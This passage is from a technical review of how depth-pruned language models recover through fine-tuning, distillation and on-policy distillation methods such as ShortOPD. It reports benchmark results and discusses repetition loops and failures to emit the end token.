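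The rewritten solutions also did less harm to other abilities. With six blocks removed, the model scored 67.4 per cent on MMLU before training, 60.0 after training on the original solutions and 65.0 after training on the rewritten ones. Mistral-7B recovered less well. With six blocks removed, the rewritten solutions raised its GSM8K score from 0.8 to 28.1 per cent, compared with 48.8 for the intact model. (The published scores for Mistral with two blocks removed and rewritten solutions are identical to Llama's with four removed, which looks like a copying error.)

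Thangarasa and colleagues also used the pruned models for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts a few tokens and a larger one keeps those that match its own output. With ten blocks removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the average accepted length rose from 1.55 tokens to 3.25 after training, compared with 5.01 for the intact model. For this test they combined the weights of two trained versions, one of them trained on Alpaca. The larger model corrects the first wrong token in each draft, so the result shows that short-range prediction improved, but it doesn't show whether the pruned model can write a long answer alone.

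### Eight blocks removed, one graphics processor

Shrestha and colleagues simplified the method by discarding the original answers and having the intact model answer each prompt without seeing them. They kept every new answer, right or wrong. They removed about 25 per cent of the blocks from four chat models and trained the pruned models with QLoRA on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The prompts came from either Alpaca (about 50,000 prompts, used twice) or Dolci, a newer collection made for the Olmo 3 models (about 90,000 prompts, used once).

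They tested recognition on seven multiple-choice benchmarks and generation on GSM8K, HumanEval+, MBPP+ and XSUM summaries. The table gives the average share of the intact model's scores that Llama-3.1-8B kept with eight blocks removed by Block Influence:

| Training answers | Recognition kept | Generation kept |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, original | 65.5% | 21.3% |
| Alpaca, by the intact model | 91.4% | 61.9% |
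| Dolci, original | 87.8% | 32.2% |
| Dolci, by the intact model | 90.3% | 63.4% |

The 25.9-point gain in recognition on Alpaca is unusually large. The recognition scores for the original Alpaca answers are identical to those another group obtained with LoRA, so the two versions probably differ in training method as well as data. The version trained on the original answers also scored no better than guessing on MMLU, which accounts for a third of the difference. With Dolci prompts, the intact model's answers raised recognition by only 2.5 points. On Alpaca, they raised it by less than 2 points in Gemma2-2B and Mistral-7B.

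Generation improves more, but with fine-tuning on Dolci, more than half of the gain comes from XSUM, where the share of the original score kept rose from 6.8 to 75.4 per cent. On GSM8K the share rose from 46.9 to 75.8 per cent, and the model solved 60.1 per cent of the problems. This is close to the result of Thangarasa and colleagues, whose model kept 76 per cent of its GSM8K score with eight blocks removed.

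The model trained on the intact model's Alpaca answers kept 91.4 per cent of its recognition score and about 86 per cent of its advantage over guessing. Both figures are well above the 63.4 per cent it kept in generation at best. The other three models, after the same kind of pruning and training on their intact versions' Dolci answers, kept 42 to 47 per cent in generation.

Removing fewer blocks may give a better trade-off between quality and speed. With two blocks removed, Llama kept 86 per cent of its generation scores after fine-tuning and ran roughly 10 per cent faster, compared with 30 per cent faster with eight removed.

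### More data, more parameters and GSM8K itself

Training on more answers improved some abilities and worsened others. Shrestha and colleagues removed seven of Qwen-2.5-7B's 28 blocks and trained the pruned model on a million of the intact model's answers, about ten times as many as before. The share of the intact model's score that it kept rose from 32.9 to 53.6 per cent on GSM8K, but fell from 39.8 to 26.1 per cent on MBPP+ and from 86.1 to 71.5 per cent on XSUM, so the average hardly changed. Updating all the weights on the original number of answers also barely changed the average, which was 48.4 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for QLoRA.

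They then trained models specifically for GSM8K. Each intact model wrote eight solutions to every training problem, and the pruned version learned from them with all its weights free to change. This required three 80-gigabyte processors:

| Model | Blocks removed | Before training | Best after training | Intact | Training solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7 of 28 | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
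| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 32 | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 of 32 | – | 11.3% | 46.1% | 42.6% |

The "best" scores are the highest that each model reached on the test problems during training, so they may be slightly too high. Wrong solutions in the training data may have lowered Mistral's score, but they cannot explain most of the shortfall in the other two models.

Training can recover more than these scores show. Llama solved 60.1 per cent of the problems after less resource-intensive QLoRA training on general Dolci prompts, compared with 51.5 per cent after training on GSM8K alone. Mistral also did better with Dolci, at about 18 per cent. The GSM8K training used only 7,473 different problems, so its lack of variety may have mattered more than its similarity to the test.

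Shrestha and colleagues also added reinforcement learning on GSM8K, which does not train the model on fixed answers. This raised Qwen's score from 33 to 42 per cent of its original value and Mistral's from 40 to 61 per cent, but Mistral's score fell sharply when training continued for too long.

*FlexiGPT* (Smith, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces each removed block with the shared weights of a similar remaining block plus a LoRA correction, then trains on a billion tokens. Sharing weights saves memory, but running the replacement block still takes computation.

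### Arithmetic and brackets after training

The abilities that fail when blocks are removed recover unevenly. Shrestha and colleagues repeated their short tests on the pruned Qwen after training it on the intact model's Dolci answers:

| Test | Intact | Seven blocks removed | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first token | 96% | 37% | 74% |
| Arithmetic, written answer | 80% | 22% | 59% |
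| Missing closing bracket | 85% | 40% | 49.5% |

Training recovered more than 60 per cent of the loss on both arithmetic tests, but only about a fifth of the loss on closing brackets. The trained models still wrote programs with undefined variables and unbalanced brackets.

To find out why the trained Qwen still failed on GSM8K, Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classify 100 wrong answers from the intact model and 100 from the trained one. Faulty logic alone accounted for 67 of the intact model's errors and 66 of the trained model's, while errors in arithmetic alone rose from 14 to 23. They conclude that calculation causes a larger share of the trained model's failures.

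But the trained model gets about 71 per cent of the problems wrong, compared with 11 per cent for the intact model. For every 100 problems, failures due to logic alone therefore rise from about 7 to 47, and those involving arithmetic from about 2 to 20. Failures involving arithmetic increase by a larger factor, but faulty logic alone causes most of the additional failures.

### Distillation with 94 billion tokens

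NVIDIA has published Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, a depth-pruned model with a far larger training budget. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* how they made it from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no chat training. They removed 16 consecutive blocks of the 32, choosing the ones whose removal did least harm to accuracy on WinoGrande. With blocks 16 to 31 removed, accuracy was 59.5 per cent before any retraining. Removing 16 scattered blocks that each had little effect on the loss reduced accuracy to 50 per cent, the score for guessing.

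NVIDIA did not have Meta's training data, so the team first trained the intact model on about 100 billion tokens of their own collection. They call this step teacher correction, because the intact model gives poorer targets on unfamiliar text. They then distilled its token probabilities into the pruned model over 94 billion tokens. They also made a width-pruned model of similar size. The scores before and after chat training were:

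| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Depth-pruned | Width-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, before chat training | 65.3% | 58.7% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K, before | 48.6% | 16.8% | 41.2% |
| MMLU, after chat training | 69.4% | 61.2% | 59.9% |
| GSM8K, after | 83.8% | 71.1% | 79.8% |
| HumanEval, after | 72.6% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

Distillation alone recovered most of the depth-pruned model's MMLU score but only about a third of its GSM8K score. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the first Minitron paper, recommends pruning width instead of depth in models of up to 15 billion parameters. For models that lose much of their depth, the paper recommends matching the intact model's intermediate vectors as well as its output probabilities. Sreenivas and colleagues matched only the output probabilities, so their result may not be the best that distillation can achieve.

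The public checkpoint of the depth-pruned model predates the chat training. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it on self-generated answers to Dolci prompts, and it then scored 23.9 per cent on GSM8K and 15.3 per cent on MBPP+. They report that the model kept 49.2 per cent of the original GSM8K score, using the base Llama's 48.6 per cent as the original. The chat version scored 79.3 per cent in their tests, and the pruned model kept only 30 per cent of that score. The model also remained poor at single-digit arithmetic.

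NVIDIA's model scored 71.1 per cent after further training on mathematics and code, then on general instructions, and finally two rounds of preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. Most of the rise from 16.8 per cent therefore came after the 94 billion tokens of distillation, although the distillation may have made the later training more effective.

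The rise does not show that the later stages restored what the missing blocks had done. They may instead have taught the model school mathematics afresh, since the same stages raised the width-pruned model's score by 39 points. NVIDIA also included five worked examples in the test before chat training and none in the test after it.

### Stopping after training on complete answers

None of these studies reports how many answers ended on their own after recovery training. Shrestha and colleagues report changes in response length only for models with one block removed, and their classification of GSM8K errors has no category for unfinished answers.

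Training a pruned model on complete answers should make it more likely to stop after one, provided that each training answer ends with the end token and the loss includes that token. Shrestha and colleagues trained their models on GSM8K with two passes over 53,806 solutions, which would have given each model nearly 108,000 examples of stopping. Siam and colleagues greatly reduced traps in their width-pruned models with a short run of LoRA training. A checkpoint without chat training, such as NVIDIA's, may need it before it can reliably end a reply.

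The summary scores of one set of pruned Llama models may be a sign that they still failed to stop after training. All four versions below learned from the intact model's Dolci answers:

| Blocks removed from Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K score kept | XSUM score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2, by Block Influence | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| 2, from the output end | 87.1% | 3.7% |
| 8, by Block Influence | 75.8% | 75.4% |
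| 8, from the output end | 62.8% | 2.9% |

A pruned model that solves most of the mathematics problems it solved before pruning can still write. Endless output could explain its very low summary scores, because a script can find a number in a long text, whereas summary scores usually compare the whole output with a short reference. Summaries in the wrong format could also lower the scores, and the published results do not include the outputs.

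If these models do fail to stop, the cause could be the missing late blocks, but it could also be how the end token was treated during training. Another group removed eight blocks from the output end of a model and trained it on the original Alpaca answers, and it kept 63.8 per cent of its XSUM score. That group may have treated the end token differently.

Loops are harder to correct with fixed text, since good answers rarely contain them. A pruned model trained only on such answers is not trained to recover once it starts repeating itself. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Lee and colleagues' depth-pruned model still looped more than twice as often as the intact model. *ReCal* (2026) first trains the pruned model on the intact model's answers, which only partly restores accuracy, and then, in a second stage, on text the pruned model has written itself.

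## Training a pruned model on its own outputs

The second stage of *ReCal* is on-policy distillation. The pruned model generates answers, the intact model computes its own probabilities for every token in them, and training moves the pruned model towards those probabilities. "On-policy" means the training text comes from the model being trained.

A pruned model that goes wrong at 2 per cent of its tokens has a 36 per cent chance of writing 50 tokens without a mistake and a 2 per cent chance of writing 200. Most of its long answers therefore continue from its own errors, which fixed training answers rarely contain. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, compare this problem with imitation learning in robotics, where a learner copies an expert's demonstrations and later meets situations that the expert never got into. In their experiments,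 small versions of Google's T5 trained on their own outputs improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much on summarisation, translation and arithmetic as they did with ordinary distillation.

A pruned model can reach a low loss on fixed text and still generate malformed output. In *TAP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed 60 per cent of the feed-forward neurons from a 1.5-billion-parameter agent that buys products in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Distillation on fixed text cut the pruned agents' divergence from the intact one by about 84 per cent, but 87 to 93 per cent of their steps still contained malformed commands.

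### One training step

Zhang and colleagues use on-policy distillation to retrain depth-pruned Qwen3 models. At each training step, the pruned model samples eight answers to each of 64 prompts. The intact model processes these answers under teacher forcing and computes next-token probabilities at each position. Training then adjusts the pruned model's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the intact model's, and the updated model generates the answers for the next step. The method requires no reference answers or grader.

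If the intact model gives token $v$ the probability $q_t(v)$ at position $t$ and the pruned model gives it $p_t(v)$, the loss for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac12\sum_v q_t(v)\ln\frac{q_t(v)}{m_t(v)}+\frac12\sum_v p_t(v)\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{m_t(v)}\right],\qquad m_t=\frac{p_t+q_t}{2}$$

The expression in brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and never exceeds about 0.69, so a few extreme disagreements cannot dominate training. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues compare probabilities individually only for the intact model's 100 most probable tokens and add the remaining probabilities into a single total.

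Suppose that only two tokens are possible, the end token and "step". The table shows the result at a finished answer and deep inside a loop:

| Position | Intact model: end, "step" | Pruned model: end, "step" | Divergence | Gradient for the end token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a finished answer | 90%, 10% | 30%, 70% | 0.205 | −0.13 |
| Inside a loop | 1%, 99% | 2%, 98% | 0.0009 | +0.003 |

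After the finished answer, the negative gradient pushes strongly towards stopping. Inside the loop, it is about 46 times weaker and pushes away from stopping, because the intact model assigns an even higher probability to the loop continuing than the pruned model does.

### The intact model also predicts the loop

Agarwal and colleagues assume that the model in training can already write text of adequate quality, but a depth-pruned model often cannot. With nine of its 36 blocks removed, Qwen3-4B-Instruct ended most of its outputs in a loop, and Zhang and colleagues found that the intact model's predictions within these loops largely matched the pruned model's. The average divergence between the two models was 0.0014 on repeated tokens and 0.051 on ordinary ones. The intact model gave repeated tokens a geometric mean probability of 99.997 per cent, compared with about 51 per cent for ordinary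 tokens.

Loops reinforce themselves, as *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) describes, so after dozens of repetitions either model is likely to predict another. This agreement therefore does not mean that the intact model would have written the loop itself.

The loss is therefore misleading early in training. When Zhang and colleagues allowed outputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the loss was lowest at the start, when 55 to 75 per cent of outputs ended in loops. It rose to its later level after about 80 steps, as loops became less common. Since the models' predictions differ more before a loop than within it, on-policy distillation probably teaches a pruned model to avoid loops more than to escape them.

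In other experiments, repetition loops spread during training. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, trained unpruned Qwen2.5 mathematics models on their own outputs, with different models as teachers. Training went well at first, but within about 30 steps nearly every output ran to the token cap and accuracy collapsed. In their method, the reward for each sampled token is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. In the table's loop, "step" would receive $\ln(0.99/0.98)$, or +0.01, for continuing the repetition. After the collapse, repeated tokens made up about 30 per cent of the text and received four to nine times the average reward of other tokens.

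Zhang and colleagues saw loops decline instead. The two studies differ in the loss function, the teachers and the condition of the student, so it is unclear why their outcomes differed. Luo and colleagues prevented the collapse by limiting how far the student could move from a reference model and mixing complete, good solutions into the training text.

### Shortening the outputs, then lengthening them

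ShortOPD adjusts the token cap so that training spends less time on loops. It finds loops with the detector from the block-by-block sweep. It then estimates the output's useful length (the number of tokens before the loop), partly from the points where the loss and the intact model's uncertainty both drop.

The method keeps running averages of these measurements and sets a target for the cap:

| Recent outputs | Target |
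|---|---|
| More than 45% end in a loop | 1.15 times the average useful length, or the current cap if that is lower |
| Fewer than 20% end in a loop, and more than 10% reach the cap without looping | 1.25 times the current cap |
| Anything else | The current cap |

The new cap is 70 per cent of the old one plus 30 per cent of the target, rounded to a multiple of 16 and kept between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The target is 15 per cent above the average useful length, which leaves room for answers to grow. If the cap is 2,048 and the average useful length is 1,200, the target is 1,380 and the next cap is 1,840. The gap between the 20 and 45 per cent thresholds stops the cap from swinging back and forth.

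The cap fell to 1,024 when loops were common and later returned to 2,048. The loss reached its later level after 40 to 50 steps instead of about 80. A complete run took 8.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 11.1 hours at a fixed cap of 2,048 and 35.9 hours at 8,192.

The shorter outputs did not improve quality. The average generation score was 48.5 with ShortOPD, about 49.6 with the fixed 2,048 cap and 50.2 with 8,192. The adjustable cap saves time, but the large improvement over training on fixed text comes from on-policy distillation. The time saved can be used for more training, and a second pass over the prompts raised ShortOPD's score by another five points.

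The earlier paper *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) trains unpruned models on the beginnings of answers and gradually lengthens them, which cut training computation by a factor of 2 to 47 with similar results. ShortOPD instead lengthens the outputs only when the loops have become less common.

### Results with nine of 36 blocks removed

Zhang and colleagues compared ShortOPD with their three ways of training on fixed text: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on answers by the intact model, and fixed-text distillation, which here used the original answers. The generation average covers the four mathematics and programming tests and the four sets of open-ended prompts, with GPT-5.5's ratings multiplied by ten. The recognition average covers the same four multiple-choice tests as before. The results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct were:

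| Training after pruning | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Generation average | Recognition average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 5.7 | 45.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.9% | 9.4% | 26.8% | 29.2% | 21.2 | 74.9% |
| Answers by the intact model | 32.8% | 12.2% | 29.9% | 41.3% | 28.6 | 70.8% |
| Fixed-text distillation | 29.3% | 9.6% | 29.3% | 39.3% | 30.5 | 74.4% |
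| ShortOPD, one epoch | 62.7% | 42.0% | 43.9% | 49.8% | 48.5 | 67.6% |
| ShortOPD, three epochs | 72.7% | 55.2% | 54.3% | 57.2% | 55.4 | 71.6% |
| Intact model | 88.1% | 89.4% | 75.0% | 80.5% | 75.2 | 76.7% |

Because the lowest possible rating is 1, a model that gets everything wrong still has a generation average of 5. The untrained model is close to the bottom of the scale, so the claim that ShortOPD raised its score about ninefold means little. One epoch (one pass over the prompts) recovered about 62 per cent of the points lost to pruning, and three epochs recovered 72 per cent.

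ShortOPD also had more text to train on. Every method ran for 710 steps of 64 prompts, but ShortOPD used eight answers per prompt and the others used one. More fixed answers might have narrowed the gap, though when Shrestha and colleagues gave a pruned Qwen-2.5-7B about ten times as many, its average score barely improved.

Li and colleagues compared the methods more closely on width-pruned 7-billion-parameter agents, removing the same neurons and using the same number of training tokens for each method. With 60 per cent of the neurons removed, agents that learned from their own responses completed 68.7 per cent of WebShop tasks, compared with 65.6 per cent after fixed-text distillation. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, the two methods did about equally well on familiar kinds of task. The advantage on WebShop is much smaller than ShortOPD's, but the agents had narrow tasks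 and kept all their blocks.

Larger models and models that reason before answering also recovered more with ShortOPD. The generation averages with nine blocks removed were:

| Model | No training | Best fixed-text method | ShortOPD | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5.2 | 35.1 | 55.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 5.4 | 31.9 | 42.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 5.3 | 35.5 | 53.7 | 77.3 |

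The 4B reasoning model received 117 extra steps of on-policy training on mathematics, so its lead over the fixed-text methods is less certain. The 8B models did not get this extra training and still led by 11 and 18 points.

ShortOPD's lead over fixed-text distillation was smaller after width pruning. Zhang and colleagues removed 29.5 per cent of Qwen3-4B-Instruct's parameters without deleting any blocks. Fixed-text distillation then brought the generation average to 43.7, and ShortOPD brought it to 51.5. Both scores were higher than after depth pruning, although width pruning had removed more parameters.

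Zhang and colleagues used only Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. Every model they retrained after depth pruning alone had lost a quarter of its blocks. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that on-policy distillation works only when student and teacher have compatible ways of reasoning. A pruned model and its original should meet this condition in any family, but families may differ in how much of the model can be removed before its own outputs become useless for training.

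### Fixed text is better for recognition

After ordinary fine-tuning, the pruned model scored within two points of the intact one on recognition but recovered less than a quarter of the lost generation score. ShortOPD did better on generation and worse on recognition. One likely reason is that a recognition test resembles training on fixed text, because in both the model assigns probabilities to text it did not write.

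Training a pruned model on its own outputs can complement ordinary fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues applied ShortOPD to a model after ordinary fine-tuning, its average recognition score rose to 76.8 per cent, level with the intact model's. They did not report its generation scores.

In ReCal's experiments, on-policy distillation added less after fine-tuning on the intact model's answers. For one width-pruned Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning raised average accuracy on three years of AIME problems from 2.2 to 36.8 per cent, and on-policy distillation then raised it to 41.7. The intact model scored 61.4 per cent.

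### Why reinforcement learning fails from a cold start

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own outputs, but it usually gives one reward for a whole answer, such as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Zhang and colleagues tested two common methods, PPO and GRPO, on models with nine blocks removed. They used 29,585 mathematics and programming prompts and gave ShortOPD the same ones:

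| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, PPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4B, GRPO | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 4B, ShortOPD | 58.7% | 38.0% | 41.5% | 44.4% |
| 8B, PPO | 14.8% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 8B, GRPO | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 8B, ShortOPD | 76.9% | 39.6% | 40.2% | 42.4% |

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Luo and colleagues note that a group with no correct answers produces no useful update. If a pruned model has a 1.1 per cent chance of solving each problem, 91 per cent of its groups of eight will contain no correct answer. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, but that network also has almost no successes to learn from. Training the pruned model to match the intact model's probabilities provides a target at every token, even in a wrong answer.

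Reinforcement learning can still help once other training has restored some ability. *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation* (2026) studied heavily pruned models that control robots. Distillation on fixed data raised one model's success rate from 0.8 to 89.7 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 94.8. NVIDIA also used distillation before GRPO on its depth-pruned reasoning model, as *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes. Zhang and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning after ShortOPD, so their result shows only that reinforcement learning is a poor first step after a large cut.

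### The model recovers what its prompts cover

To find out how much the choice of prompts matters, Zhang and colleagues left out one kind at a time. They replaced the missing prompts with more of the other two kinds, so the amount of training stayed the same:

| Prompts | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Generation average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 62.7% | 42.0% | 43.9% | 49.8% | 48.5 |
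| No programming | 58.5% | 33.4% | 0.6% | 2.3% | 35.0 |
| No mathematics | 8.0% | 6.0% | 28.7% | 43.2% | 30.5 |
| No general instructions | 54.2% | 28.8% | 48.2% | 50.2% | 39.0 |

Programming ability stayed close to zero unless the training prompts included programming, even though the intact model could supply good targets. If the main damage were a general mismatch where the blocks were removed, training on any prompts should repair much of it. Pruning may therefore damage different abilities in different ways, or the model may have to relearn some of them. Leaving out mathematics prompts also lowered the programming scores, so some of the repair transfers between subjects. A user who retrains a pruned model on a narrow set of prompts could easily overlook an ability that did not recover.

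### Do the retrained models end their answers?

On-policy distillation can teach stopping more directly than fixed text can. When the pruned model completes an answer but doesn't stop, the intact model gives the end token a high probability, which corrects the pruned model at that point. The cap on output length limits this benefit, because an answer that needs 1,500 tokens provides no example of stopping when the cap is 1,024. *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026) reports that cutting outputs short changes what the model learns. It compensates by choosing the cut-off points at random and giving more weight to the later tokens that remain. For example, a position that half the outputs reach would count double. This method reduced generated tokens by 25 to 48 per cent with similar accuracy.

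Zhang and colleagues do not report how many answers ended with the end token after training. The decline in loops is encouraging, but an output can fail to stop without looping. ShortOPD raised its cap on output length only when a running average showed that more than 10 per cent of recent outputs reached the cap without looping. The tests could not reveal this kind of failure either, because Zhang and colleagues limited GSM8K answers to 512 tokens and cut off loops on MATH-500.

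Failure to stop can persist after training. In ReCal, one width-pruned version of Qwen3-8B ran to the 20,480-token cap on 76.8 per cent of its AIME answers after both stages of training. This percentage does not separate loops from unfinished reasoning or from extra text after a complete answer.

On-policy distillation can also cause failure to stop when the teacher uses a different end token. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained unpruned base models with chat models as teachers. In the Qwen3 pair, the student's probability for its usual end token fell from about 80 per cent early in training to almost zero, because the teacher gave a higher probability to another end token.

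Suppose the student gives its usual end token a probability of 80 per cent, while the teacher gives that token 1 per cent and a different end token 90 per cent. The reward for the student's token is then $\ln(0.01/0.80)$, or −4.4, although both models are likely to stop. Summing the probabilities of all end tokens changes the reward to $\ln(0.91/0.80)$, or +0.13. This correction greatly reduced the excess length in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

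Zhang and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training each pruned model with its unpruned original as the teacher. Someone who prunes a base model and uses the chat version as the teacher would have to correct for it. Even with the correction, a model can fail to end its outputs later in training. In one of Yang and colleagues' corrected runs, with a model called K2-Horizon, the probability of stopping eventually fell towards zero and almost every output reached the length cap.
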